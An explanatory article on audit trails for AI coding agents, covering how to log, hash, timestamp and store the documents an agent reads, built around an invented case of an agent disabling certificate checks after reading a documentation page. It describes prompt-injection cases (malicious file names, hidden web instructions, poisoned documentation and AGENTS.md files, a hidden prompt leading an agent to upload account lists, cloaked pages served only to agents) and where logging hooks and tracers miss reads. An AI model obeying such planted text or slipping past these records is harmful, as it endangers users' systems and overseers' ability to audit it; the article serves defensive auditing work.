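# Caching, Timestamping and Hashing What an AI Coding Agent Reads: Audit Trails from Document to Commit

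## What the record is for and what it must show

An AI coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to read material, run commands and change code. It usually reads a lot before it changes anything, including source files, project instructions, bug reports, web pages and the output of its own commands. An audit trail for such an agent records what it read and keeps copies of the documents, so that somebody can later work out how a change to the code came about. Programmers save their changes as commits in a version-control system, most often Git, but a commit doesn't include what the agent read before making the change.

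Coding agents have spread quickly. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of agents and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted one by February 2026.

### From a request to a commit

The harness is the program around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent. The harness first assembles the context, which is everything the model receives in one call: standing instructions, a list of available tools, the project's own instruction files, the name of the working folder and, last, the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the context and calls the model again. This can go on for hundreds of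 tool calls. The agent edits files along the way, and the agent or the developer commits them at the end.

Codex resends the whole conversation with each call, so a document the agent reads early on stays in the model's context until the conversation grows too long. The harness then replaces the conversation with a shorter version, a step known as compaction. In Codex, the shorter version includes an encrypted item that the user cannot read. By the time the agent writes the code that a document prompted, the document may remain in the context only as part of a summary.

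### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer at an online shop asks an agent to upgrade the library through which the shop takes card payments. The agent reads the repository's instruction file, an issue in which a colleague reports certificate errors, an online documentation page and two snippets from search results. The page advises turning off certificate checking. The shop's program uses this check to confirm that the server it connects to belongs to the payment company. Without it, anyone able to intercept the connection can pose as the company and read or alter the payments. The agent changes the setting, the tests pass and the commit goes in. A month later somebody notices the setting, opens the page to see where it came from, and finds no such advice.

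The commit would look the same whether the page's maintainers made a mistake and corrected it, an attacker planted the advice and then removed it, or the page never contained the advice and the workaround came from the model's training data.

### Reasons for keeping a record

If an attacker planted the advice, the shop has suffered a prompt injection, in which the model follows text in a document as if it were an instruction from its user. Any outside source can carry such text. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes cases in commercial products. In the Windsurf editor, a malicious file name was enough because the harness added the name to the prompt. In versions of Cursor before 2.0, a visit to a website with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to run commands on the developer's machine without approval.

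Harmful text can look like ordinary documentation. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) considers an attacker who edits only a project's documentation, so that an agent installs a package from the wrong source, under the wrong name or in a vulnerable version. The repository contains no malicious code, and projects often merge documentation changes automatically. After such an incident, a team wants to know which document contained the text and which other commits came from runs in which an agent read it.

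Probably more often, the document is just out of date. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, cite a survey that flagged possibly outdated code references in the instruction files of 23% of 356 repositories. In 732 runs, they had agents fix bugs with one of three real stale instructions left as it was, corrected or removed. With the stale instruction in place, agents ran an obsolete test command in 78 of 80 runs. They never used an obsolete code location, but their tasks did not require it. Nearly every run fixed its bug, so the success rate did not reveal the detours, and no agent repaired the instruction file. Stale documents can also affect the code itself. *Codified Context* (2026) reports a case in which a specification of combat rules still listed data fields that the developers had replaced, and the agent routed its damage calculations through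 the deprecated path.

The developer who approved a change, the maintainers of the page the agent read and the agent's vendor could each blame one of the others for it. A good record can establish what text was in the model's context and when, but not who is responsible for the change. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) makes the same distinction between provenance records, which support auditing, and the project's own review rules, which have to specify which human is responsible for a contribution.

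Scientists have also long wanted records of this kind so that they can repeat a piece of work. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Samuel and Mietchen. Among 10,388 published biomedical notebooks whose declared software would install, 1,203 ran without error and 879 reproduced the original result. Agents make repetition harder because a later run may read a different web page. Saving the documents removes that difference, but the model can still write different code from the same input.

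Research on scientific workflows calls such a record provenance, and distinguishes the steps someone planned from the steps that ran. For an agent, the steps that ran matter most, because it chooses them as it goes. Software security uses a similar record, the list of build inputs. Under SLSA, a framework Google proposed in 2021, the service that builds a program writes a statement about the build, which can list the source code and dependencies used, with their hashes. The comparison is limited because a compiler processes its source files by fixed rules, whereas an agent may read forty documents and act on one.

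### Three questions

The shop's investigators need to find out whether the agent read the page, whether the record of that reading is true and unchanged, and whether the page affected the code.

Here, reading a page means that its text entered the agent's context. A log line with a web address and a success code is weaker evidence of this than it looks. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) fetched 7,293 pages with a simple client and examined those that returned status 200, the web server's code for success. By automatic labels, 20.9% of these responses lacked the page's main content and instead contained a bot check, an error page or an empty frame whose scripts had not run. A closer review of a held-out part of the data lowered the estimate for that part from 25.5% to 20.0%, so the 20.9% figure may be somewhat high. If the shop's agent received a bot check, the log would still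 show a successful visit even though the agent never saw the advice.

A record can also be clear but wrong, because the harness logged something other than what it passed to the model or somebody edited the log after the setting came to light. A subtler error is to confuse what happened with what the model wrote about it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats a tool's response or a file's hash as an observation, and a model's statement about what the response means as an interpretation. When a log stores both in one generic message field, later readers tend to take the interpretation as fact. Suppose the shop's agent ended its run with a message that it had followed the official documentation. That message is evidence only of what the model wrote, and a reader would have to check the bytes of the page to see what the documentation advised.

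Even a perfect record of what an agent read does not show whether the reading affected the code it wrote. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, planted instruction files that urged agents to leave out defensive checks, and compared the resulting code with code written without the file. They used 36 tasks, three agent set-ups and two versions of each file, one mild and one forceful. The share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. In 30 of 204 pairs of runs, only one of the two results was secure, and in 15 of those it was the one written without the file. Chance alone could produce that split, but with a single run per condition, the experiment could not rule out a real effect.

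The agents' own remarks did not help much. In 18 sessions the model's reasoning called the file an attack; compared with the run without the file, three of those sessions lost security and two gained it. The shop therefore cannot use the commit or the agent's explanation of it to show that the page was the cause. The colleague's issue already mentioned certificate errors, and the model may have already known the workaround. To test whether the page was the cause, somebody would have to run the agent again without it, more than once, and see whether the same line appears.

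Finding the step that caused a failure in a log is hard, even for methods designed to do it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, on which the best of three early methods identified the right step in 14.2% of cases. They attribute part of the difficulty to the logs, which omit much of what enters and leaves the context.

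### Hash, stored copy and timestamp

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, changing one character produces a different fingerprint, and finding two documents with the same fingerprint is infeasible in practice. If the shop had kept a hash of the page from the day of the run, it could show that the page online today is not the one the agent read. It still couldn't show what the earlier page advised, because nobody can recover the text from its hash.

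For that, the shop needs to store the bytes of the document as they were at the time of reading. The web address is a poor substitute because the content behind it can change. Klein and Van de Sompel, in *Content referenced in scholarly articles is drifting*, report that as much as 75% of the web content cited in scholarly articles had changed to some degree within three years. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites a figure of about half for doctoral theses. These counts include changes that may not matter to a reader. Zhang examined the sources behind expert-verified answers and put the rate of silent drift at 5.8%. Zhang also found that the rate would have appeared as 21.9% if every response with HTTP status 200 had been counted as content. None of these studies looked at software documentation in particular.

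A stored copy doesn't prove when it was made, since anyone could have typed it yesterday. A timestamp states when something happened or existed, so it can place the reading before the commit and before the correction of the page. But a timestamp without a hash or a copy doesn't show what the content was, and a computer's owner can set its clock to any time. A useful read record therefore names the document and the run, gives the time, and includes a hash that matches the stored copy. A party that controls all of this can still invent it afterwards, so some systems link each record to the previous one in a hash chain or give a hash to an outsider as an anchor. Documents can be too large or too sensitive to keep in full, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, and the record then keeps the hash without the copy.

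### What Git records by itself

Git already records some of this for the code. According to Git's documentation, a commit contains the full set of files in that version, the IDs of its parent commits, an author and a committer with a time for each, and a message. Its ID is a cryptographic hash of its contents, so nobody can alter a commit and keep the ID. The contents can still be lost, because Git may delete commits that no branch or other reference leads to.

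The guarantee is also only as strong as the hash function, as LWN, a news site for Linux developers, has noted. Git has used SHA-1 from the beginning. Git's list of planned changes describes practical attacks on SHA-1, though Git has protections against them. The list names SHA-256 as the default for new repositories from version 3.0. In September 2026, that version had no release date and SHA-1 was still the default, according to DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the Horizon*.

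The author's name is weaker evidence. Git takes names and dates from settings on the user's machine, and the name "has no effect on authentication", according to the manual page *git-commit(1)*. Developers can sign their commits with a cryptographic key, but *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma, Kancherla and colleagues, 2025) found verified signatures on only about 10% of commits in 60 popular repositories, ranging from under 3% in machine learning projects to 28% in security projects. Even a verified signature does not always guarantee the named author's consent, and GitHub's *About commit signature verification* describes a "partially verified" status for such commits. Many agents add a line to the commit message that names them as co-author but does not record what they read. Users can switch this line off, as Robbes and colleagues note.

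Git has no field for recording what an agent read. The commit contains the text of the shop's instruction file, since a commit covers unchanged files too, but it doesn't record that the agent opened the file. If the agent read a draft that nobody committed, the text is missing too. The issue is stored on the hosting site, outside the commit. The documentation page and the two search snippets came over the network and left no trace in the repository, unless the harness or an added format, such as Agent Trace, attached a record of the session.

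## Catching everything the agent reads

Knowing later what an agent read requires recording it during the run. The recording program can run inside the harness, in the operating system, on the network, or in front of the model's API (the address where the harness sends its requests). None of these positions covers every route by which text reaches the model.

### Routes into the context

Agents do most of their reading through tool calls. A file tool returns all or part of a file. The Read tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepts a starting line and a number of lines, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, so a record that gives only the file's name may overstate what the model received. A shell command can print one file or search a thousand, but the harness receives only the output. Claude Code's web tool runs a prompt on the page it fetches, so it may return an extract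 rather than the page itself. External tool servers, which agents usually reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), return issues, database rows or chat messages. Screenshots arrive as images, which a text log cannot store.

The harness also adds material without a tool call, so a log of tool calls misses it. It loads instruction files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md when a session starts, and sometimes more when the agent enters a subfolder. It may add notes the agent saved in earlier sessions. If the user mentions a file with an @ sign, Claude Code inserts the file's contents while it builds the prompt. Operators of external tool servers also write some of the tool descriptions in the context.

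This added material can be large. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, ran 1,911 releases of five coding agents, each in an empty folder with the same 21-character prompt, and captured the first request to the main model from 1,886 of them. In each agent's latest release, the prompt made up less than 0.1% of the request. Claude Code's 20 tool definitions took up 57,346 of the 74,078 characters in its request. A longer prompt would have had a larger share, but all of this text was in the context before the agent opened any files. The instructions or tools also changed in 29% of updates from one release to the next. One Claude Code release replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool, and the next release restored them a day later. A log therefore needs to record the harness's exact version.

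Sub-agents are easy to miss because each one reads in a separate model session with its own context. The main agent gives a sub-agent part of the work and gets back only a report, so it may write code based on a web page that was never in its own context.

A search on the model provider's servers is the hardest route to cover. The harness only enables search in its request. The provider runs the search, sometimes against a cached index, and passes the results to the model. The text of those results may never reach the developer's machine.

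### Hooks in the harness

A hook is a small program that the harness runs at a fixed point. Before a tool call, Claude Code passes the hook the session's ID, the working folder, the tool's name and the tool's input. After a successful call, a second hook also receives the result. A hook that appends this information to a file produces a simple read log. Hooks cover file tools, shell commands, web tools and MCP tools, and they also run inside sub-agents, where they receive each sub-agent's ID. A separate event fires whenever a CLAUDE.md file loads, and it includes the file's path and the reason for loading it. It doesn't include the text, so the hook has to copy the file.

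The hooks still miss some files. A file mentioned with an @ sign triggers no tool event, although a setting can make the agent open such files with its tools instead. The event for instruction files fires for AGENTS.md only when a CLAUDE.md file imports or links to it, not when Claude Code reads it directly.

The result a hook receives can also differ from what the model receives. Claude Code replaces very long command output with a file path and a short preview. Another hook may replace a tool's result, for example to remove passwords. Because hooks for the same event run in parallel, a logging hook could then store text that the model never received.

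Hooks tend to fail silently. If the script has a mistyped path, crashes or times out, Claude Code by default carries on with the action. A wrong filter has the same effect. The pattern `mcp__memory` appears to cover every tool on a server called "memory" but matches none of them, and a hook that covers only Bash never runs when the agent uses PowerShell on Windows. Since version 2.1.295, users can make a failed hook block the action. If they do this for the hook that runs after each batch of tool calls, a failure stops the agent before the next model call, so the model doesn't receive unlogged results.

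The harness's own transcript can be incomplete, although copying it looks simpler. Claude Code writes that file with a delay, so it may lack the latest messages when a hook reads it. A harness can also leave events out of its own logs.

Gryph, an open-source tool from the security company SafeDep, installs hooks in existing coding agents and records each file read, file write, command and tool call in a database on the user's machine. The summary of one sample session lists 111 files read, 73 files written and 51 commands. In *Gryph*, the post introducing the tool, its developer recalls seeing Claude Code read a file of secrets and then run a Python command while working on a public GitHub issue. The agent was doing nothing wrong, but the developer had no convenient record of what it had done.

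Gryph 0.7.0 supports seven agents, according to its manual, SafeDep's *Gryph* (2026). By default it stores hashes of file contents and shortened command output, so the shop might not be able to recover the text. For Claude Code, the manual lists the hooks for tool calls and notifications, but not the event for instruction files. The shop's instruction file could therefore enter the context without being recorded in Gryph's database. Gryph installs these hooks in the user's local settings, which Claude Code's cloud sessions do not read, according to Anthropic. At the default level, Gryph also stored sensitive text that it should have removed, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Safedep/Gryph package* (2026).

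### K-Dense BYOK and opaque commands

Hooks can miss files that an agent reads through shell commands. A hook receives the command and its output, and in some set-ups Claude Code adds a possibly incomplete list of the files the command changed, but not the files it read. The same problem arises for the log in K-Dense BYOK, an open-source research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer.

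A background program runs the agent, Kady, and writes the log from the same stream of events that drives the user interface. Each tool call adds one line to a text file in the project folder. The line records the tool, its inputs, the time, the run, the model, and the files the call read and wrote, with a SHA-256 hash of each file. Kady can read and write files, run commands and keep a notebook of its reasoning, but it has no tool for writing to this log. Brueckner and colleagues want to check the model's claims against the log, which would be no better as evidence than those claims if the model could write to it. However, the operating system doesn't enforce this separation. Kady runs shell commands with the researcher's permissions, and the log is an ordinary file, so a command could in principle change it.

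Every link between a step and a file has a label. If a tool names the file it works on, as the reading and editing tools do, the link is "observed". For a shell command, the program compares the working folder before and after, then labels the command's links to the changed files "observed", or "inferred" if a neighbouring step could have made the change. A link supported only by the model's own statement is "declared", and the program never upgrades it.

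This comparison has a serious weakness for auditing what an agent reads, because it finds only files that a command changed. If Kady prints a file with a shell command or runs a script that loads one, the comparison misses the read. The log records only the command, so an auditor has to guess from it what Kady read.

The recorder also has fixed limits, and it marks the step whenever it reaches one:

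| Limit | What the log shows beyond it |
|---|---|
| 20,000 files per comparison | The step was too large to compare fully |
| 512 MB per file | The file's size and time stamp, with a note that it has no hash |
| 200 file links per step | How many further links the recorder dropped |
| 4 KB of tool arguments per step | A shortened preview of the arguments |

The log also records when a comparison fails or has no earlier state to start from, but it does not show other gaps. The recorder misses a rewrite that preserves a file's size and modification time, and it can miss changes made by a command that finishes before the first survey of the folder is complete. It does not yet record jobs on remote machines. When Kady hands work to a specialist, which is K-Dense's name for a sub-agent, the program reconstructs the files afterwards from the specialist's own record. It does this only one level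 deep, so the main log omits any work that the specialist delegates in turn. Brueckner and colleagues compared K-Dense BYOK with two commercial platforms, but scored the files that each platform delivered and did not test how complete the log was.

### Tracing in the operating system

A recorder can find out which files a command read by watching the operating system. Several research tools do this with eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator attach small programs to events in the kernel, the core of the system. The kernel checks each program before running it.

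*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to collect two streams. The first is the text exchanged between the harness and the model, which AgentSight copies from the harness's encryption library just before each request is encrypted and just after each reply is decrypted. The second lists the programs that the agent and its child processes start, the files they open and the network connections they make.

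AgentSight then links the two streams. It follows the process tree back to the agent, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model reply, and matches file names, web addresses and commands in the reply with those in the system events. A second model checks the combined trace for anything suspicious.

In one test, an agent had to build a C project whose README sent it to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt led the agent to read the system's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight captured the steps from the page to the upload and merged 521 events into 37. It slowed the agent by 2.9% on average across three programming tasks, though Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times. The case resembles the shop's because it connects a web page with what the agent did next. But AgentSight links events partly by timing, and two events can be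 close together by chance.

In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one session write a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, and a later session read the file and followed it. AgentSight's method cannot connect the two sessions, because they share no process and are too far apart in time. AgentLoupe gives each exchange with the model a label and attaches that label to any file the agent then writes. When the second session opened AGENTS.md, the label led back to the exchange that had produced the instruction. A team could use this to find where a stored memory or an instruction file came from. The tool added 4.5% to 8.0% to the running time of three tasks. Bao and colleagues tested it on only two attacks and have not yet measured how often it makes false links or misses real ones.

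A simpler approach is to trace files and processes instead of model traffic. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this, counting a read only if the operation succeeded and returned data. In the paper's test, the agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program later read it. Langfuse, a service that records what the agent's own software reports, did not record the later read. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each set-up.

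However, file tracing records far more than the model receives. If the shop's agent searches the repository for the word "certificate", the search program opens every file and prints perhaps six lines. A test run loads hundreds of library files and may print only the word "passed". The trace lists all these files as read by the agent's processes, although almost none of their text entered the context. By design, Agent-Warden adds to this excess by linking a parent process, when its child ends, to whatever influenced the child, even if the parent never used the child's output.

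Agent-Warden also misses reads made through memory mapping, in which a program treats a file as part of its own memory, or through io_uring, a newer Linux interface for reading and writing. Copying the model traffic can fail too, because the tracer has to attach to the right functions in the right encryption library. If a harness comes with a different library, the tracer misses its traffic until somebody adapts the tool. Most developers also need administrator rights to load such tracers.

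### The network and the model request

A network proxy relays traffic between the developer's machine and the internet. The simplest network record is a list of connections. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to audit what an AI coding agent* (2026) describes such a log for OpenShell, the company's sandbox for agents. The log records the host, port and calling program for each outgoing connection, and whether the sandbox allowed it. For the shop, this would show that the agent contacted the documentation site, but not which page it fetched or what the page advised, because encryption hides both.

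A proxy can decrypt the traffic if the developer's machine trusts the certificate that the proxy presents in place of the website's. It then has the page exactly as the site sent it, before the harness extracts the text. Some programs reject the substitute certificate and fail to connect, with the same kind of certificate error that the shop's colleague reported in the issue. Others ignore the proxy settings and connect directly. Local files cross the network only inside requests to the model, so a proxy that skips those requests misses every file.

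A gateway is a proxy for those requests alone. The developer configures the harness to send them to the gateway, which stores each request, forwards it to the provider and stores the reply. The harness connects to the gateway directly, so the gateway doesn't need a substitute certificate. Paixão and colleagues captured requests in much the same way, using a local server in place of the provider, and stored each one in full with its hash.

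The stored request is the best evidence of what the model received. The model cannot open the developer's files or browser by itself, so it has only what the request contains, unless the provider adds something or stores part of the conversation. A process may have opened a file without its text reaching the model. The request also includes material that the harness adds automatically, such as instruction files, files mentioned with an @ sign, memory notes, tool descriptions and screenshots, all in their final form after any shortening or replacement. An investigator can compare successive requests to see when a document entered the context and when compaction removed it.

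The request doesn't always show where a text came from. Each message has a role, such as "user" or "assistant", but Paixão and colleagues found that Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put some of their own text in user messages. Both also sometimes inserted a reply that the model had not written. For tool results, hooks can supply the origin. Claude Code's hooks receive an ID for each tool call, and the next request includes the same ID with the result, so a program can match each result to its call.

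A gateway also misses any request that takes another path. An agent running in a vendor's cloud may never use it, and a harness may send some jobs, such as writing a title for the session, to a second model at a different address. But if the gateway breaks down, the agent usually stops and somebody notices, whereas a broken hook can go unnoticed for weeks.

### The shop's five documents

Suppose the shop's harness has hooks like Claude Code's. The agent's instruction file is a CLAUDE.md, the agent reads the issue with a command-line program, and the model provider runs the search on its own servers. Hooks and a gateway would then record the following:

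| Document | Hooks | Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Path and reason for loading; the hook has to copy the text | Full text |
| Colleague's issue | The command and its output | The output as the model received it |
| Documentation page | The address and the web tool's result | The web tool's result |
| First search snippet | Nothing | The text, if the provider returns it |
| Second search snippet | Nothing | The text, if the provider returns it |

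If the web tool returns the whole page, both records contain the advice to turn off certificate checking. If a second model first reduced the page to an extract, the records contain only that extract, and the gateway has the full page only if the request to the second model also went through it. A trace of file reads would show the instruction file, probably none of the other four documents, and many files that the tests loaded.

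With both hooks and a gateway, the shop would have the text and origin of three documents, but it might have no text from the snippets.

### What "every document" can mean

A team can aim to record every text and image in the requests that the harness sends, and the origin of each where hooks or tracing supply it. It cannot promise to record what the provider adds on its own servers. It also should not list every file that a process opened, because the few documents the model received would be hard to find among thousands it never received.

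Even a log with this narrower aim will have gaps, so a missing entry could mean either that the agent did not read the document or that nobody recorded that it did. Some tools mark incomplete records. Bao and colleagues capture at most about 128 KiB of each encrypted record and flag messages that are cut short or have lost data. When Claude Code lists the files that a shell command changed, it can mark the list as incomplete. It can separately flag that another command ran at the same time and may have made some of the changes.

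Marks of this kind help only when the recorder captured something. The log should therefore start each run by listing the harness version, the active hooks and the unmonitored routes. Each later gap needs its own entry with the time, the route, the cause and whatever is known about the missing document. A program can find some gaps by comparing tool-call IDs. If an ID appears in the gateway's requests but not in the hook's log, the hook failed or did not cover that tool.

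For the shop's two snippets, such an entry would record when the provider ran a search and that the provider returned no text from the results. The investigators would then know that either snippet could have contained the advice.

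## Copying and hashing a document

A web page changes form several times before it reaches the model. When the shop's agent opened the documentation page, the server sent a compressed file. The harness unpacked it into HTML (the code that describes a web page), converted the HTML into plain text, and may have cut the text to fit a size limit. Each version has different bytes and therefore a different hash. An investigator who compares the hash of the HTML with the hash of the plain text will find a mismatch even if nobody has tampered with either.

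### Versions of a page

| Version | What it contains | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Server's bytes | The HTML as the site sent it, often compressed, including comments and hidden text | What the site sent to the agent |
| Page after its scripts have run | The content a browser would display, including text that scripts load | What a person might have seen |
| Extracted text | The words, without most of the layout | What the harness's converter kept |
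| Text in the context | The part that the harness passed on, after any shortening | What the model received |

A person and an agent can get different text from the same page. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) note in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* that the major AI vendors' crawlers do not run a page's scripts, so they miss any text the scripts load, which can be nearly all of the page's text. HTML can also contain text that never appears on the screen. Chen and colleagues searched for such text in comments, image descriptions, hidden page elements and invisible Unicode characters. A screenshot omits all of this, but a converter may pass some of it to the model, so a team that suspects a prompt injection needs the bytes the server sent.

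Two tools in the same agent can also return different versions of a document. *Key Findings for Codex’s Web Search Behavior, GPT-interpreted* reports tests in which Codex's web tool returned a line-numbered window of extracted text, and only curl, a command-line download program, returned the raw response.

If a team can keep only one version, it should keep the text that was in the model's context, because no other version shows what the model received. The next most useful version is the bytes the server sent. The team can extract the text from them again if it recorded the converter and its version, but it can't rebuild the HTML from the text. If the agent used a browser, the page as it was after its scripts ran is also worth keeping, since running them again later may give a different result.

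### A sample read record

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) defines a record for each entry in an agent's long-term memory. The record includes an identifier, the writer, a time, a hash of the source data, a hash of the context when the entry was written, and a signature. A read record needs similar fields, plus the details of the fetch. The invented record below describes the shop's documentation page and shows only the first eight characters of each hash.

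| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Record ID | `read-0017` | Lets other records refer to this one |
| Run and agent | `run-5c21`, main agent | Separates this reading from other runs and from sub-agents |
| Tool call | `call-09`, web tool | Matches the result to the request sent to the model |
| Harness | Version 4.2.1 | Identifies the code that shortened the text |
| Address requested | `/upgrade` on the documentation site | Shows what the agent asked for |
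| Address reached | `/v5/upgrade` on the same site | Shows where a redirect led |
| Request details | Agent's declared name, English, no login | Lists things that may change the site's response |
| Source | Live fetch | Rules out an older copy from a cache |
| Time of fetch | 14 October 2026, 14:02:07 UTC | Dates the content |
| Time passed to model | 14 October 2026, 14:02:09 UTC | Dates the reading |
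| Response | Status 200, HTML, gzip compression | Helps to interpret the stored bytes |
| Server's bytes | SHA-256 `7be1940c`, 11,930 bytes | Identifies the response |
| Extracted text | SHA-256 `c20f5a86`, 9,412 characters, converter 2.3 | Allows a check of the conversion |
| Text in context | SHA-256 `51d8e3b7`, characters 1 to 8,000 | Identifies what the model received |
| Stored copies | Server's bytes and text in context | Shows which versions an investigator can open |
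| Known gaps | Harness ran no scripts and dropped the last 1,412 characters | Prevents wrong conclusions from missing text |

An investigator would open the copy whose hash begins with `51d8e3b7` and look for the advice to turn off certificate checking. If the advice appeared after the 8,000th character, the server's bytes would contain it but the copy of the context would not. In that case, the site would have published the advice, but the agent would not have read it there.

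### Storing copies under their hashes

A content-addressed store uses each document's hash as its address. To save a document, a program computes the hash and looks for a file with that hash as its name. If it finds one, the store already has the same bytes and the program writes nothing. Otherwise it saves the document under that name. Anyone can then use the hash in the read record to find the copy, and check the copy by computing its hash again and comparing the two.

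Git stores the contents of files in much the same way. If 200 of the shop's runs read the same instruction file, the store holds one copy and the log has 200 records. A one-word edit to the file produces a new hash and a second copy. Sharing copies saves a lot of space for project files that rarely change, but little for web pages that print the current time. It also carries a risk, because deleting one copy removes the text for every record that points to it.

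A reader can check a content-addressed file against its address, so it doesn't matter who supplies it. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) includes 72 agents with public description files. Ten of the files were on IPFS, a network that addresses files by their content. Another 59 were ordinary web documents, and two of those had disappeared before they could be archived. A content-addressed file can also disappear if nobody stores it.

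### Canonical encoding

Two programs can write the same read record in different ways. Many logs use JSON, a text format made up of named fields. The records `{"status":200,"tool":"web"}` and `{"tool":"web","status":200}` mean the same thing, but their bytes and hashes differ. An extra space also changes the hash. If a program reads a record from a database and writes it out again, the new hash may no longer match the original.

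A canonical encoding allows only one way to write each record. The standard RFC 8785 does this for JSON by sorting the fields, removing optional spaces and writing numbers in a standard format. The agent evaluation system described in *EIO-Agents* (2026) hashes this form of each record with SHA-256. The hash still changes if a new version of the conversion software produces different content, so each record also includes the software version.

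Ouyang and Hou use a canonical form of CBOR, a compact binary format, because an ambiguous encoding may let an attacker make two different records that share one signature. For example, if a program joins fields without marking where each one ends, run 1 with call 23 and run 12 with call 3 both become "123".

Only the records should have a canonical form, and the stored documents should stay unchanged. If a program removes spaces or changes line endings in a copy, the copy no longer matches what the agent read. Git can change line endings when it checks out files on Windows, so the same committed file may have different hashes on two developers' machines.

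### A hash without a copy

Suppose the shop had kept the hash of the extracted text but no copy, and the site's maintainers could supply every old version of the page. The investigators could convert each version with the same program, hash the results and compare them with the stored hash. A match would confirm which text the agent read.

If nothing matched the hash, they couldn't tell, for example, whether an attacker had changed the page without leaving a trace in the maintainers' history or the converter had added a single space. They also couldn't recover the text from the hash, because there are far too many possible pages to try. A hash alone is therefore least useful for planted text, where nobody has a candidate to test.

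Anyone can recover short, predictable text from a plain hash by guessing. Hashing all 10,000 four-digit codes, for example, takes only a moment. Sensitive material may therefore need a keyed hash.

### Fetching the page again

Fetching the page again rarely reproduces the original hash. Chen and colleagues point out that timestamps, rotating advertisements, experiments on visitors and personalisation change a page's bytes between almost any two visits. Even when they compared only the main text of pages that the same browser fetched within a minute or two, 7.2% of sites appeared to have changed. *When Online Content Disappears*, which Zhang cites, found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later.

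Pages in a public web archive are supposed to stay the same. Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, tested this with 16,627 archived pages from 17 public archives, including the Internet Archive. They opened each page 39 times in an automated browser between 16 November 2017 and 11 January 2019. After each visit they computed a single hash from the page, its images, scripts and style sheets, their addresses and some of the headers. They left out the archives' banners and used the original code, rather than the version with rewritten links, where an archive offered it.

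Only 11.55% of the pages gave the same hash on every visit, while 16.06% gave a new one each time. About 40% had already changed by the second visit, on 18 November 2017.

The hashes often changed for trivial reasons. One page had a script that chose among three banner images at random. Some archives replaced a missing image with a copy from another date, or captured it from the live web after somebody requested it. At the archive perma.cc, an outside service disguised a page's email addresses differently each time. A single changed image changed the combined hash, so a hash of the text alone would probably have been more stable.

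These results concern pages as the archives' software displayed them. The stored files could have stayed the same, but most archives don't let the public download them. A team with its own audit trail has its own stored files and can hash them.

### WARC files

Most web archives store their pages in WARC files. A WARC file can hold many web resources, each with its request and response headers and details such as its address and capture time. The newer WACZ format packages WARC files with an index. For the shop's page, a WARC file would preserve the redirect, the status code, the name the agent gave and the response body, in a form that existing archive software can open. The standard also allows converted versions, which could hold the extracted text, but it has no standard field for the agent's run or for the part of the text that entered the context, so the shop would still need a read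 record.

A WARC file can include a hash of each response body, but Aturban and colleagues warn that this hash depends on compression. If one archiving tool requests gzip and another requests Brotli, the same page can get two different hashes. Also hashing the extracted text, as in the sample record, avoids this problem.

*ReDence* (2026), a study of scam detection, used the archiving program Browsertrix to save each website's entry page and the pages up to two links away, with a limit of 100 pages. This suits research on whole websites, but in an audit trail it would record a second visit, separate from the agent's, and the site might send Browsertrix different content. A decrypting proxy on the agent's own connection can save the response the agent received to a WARC file.

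### Pages that differ for agents

The shop's investigators cannot find the advice, but it may still be on the site, in a version that only AI agents receive. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a site could recognise an agent by its declared name, automation software or behaviour, and send it a separate page.

Chen and colleagues measured how often sites treat AI agents differently from browsers. They fetched pages with a client identified as Chrome, then with the same client identified as various AI agents. They made extra visits as Chrome to measure how much each page varied on its own. Across 4,705 popular sites, the client identified as ChatGPT-User received the same page on 74%, a refusal on 21% and an altered page on about 5%.

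Most of the altered pages had nothing to do with AI. A bot with an unknown name received altered pages on 2.9% of sites, and a repeat visit under the Chrome name returned them on 0.9%. Of the 1,326 software and documentation sites, 3.1% altered pages for visitors using AI names.

Text written for AI systems and withheld from browsers was rarer still. Chen and colleagues found it on four sites when they reviewed the results by hand, though they regard their counts as lower bounds. Two of the four served documentation for coding agents. A third, run by a major news publisher, added a bank's sponsored text for every AI name tested, but not for browsers or Google's search crawler.

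Some sites also send a plainer version in Markdown, a simple text format, to clients that ask for it. On two documentation sites, this version included an instruction to trust the page over what the agent recalled from training. This can help when a library has changed, but on the shop's page it would have made bad advice about certificates more persuasive.

The study's clients could not send requests from the AI companies' own network addresses. As a partial check, Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's real fetcher to open 180 pages that sites had refused to their imitation of it, and it received 77% of them. The study's refusal rates are therefore too high for that fetcher. A site could also serve altered pages only to verified agents, and the study would mostly miss them.

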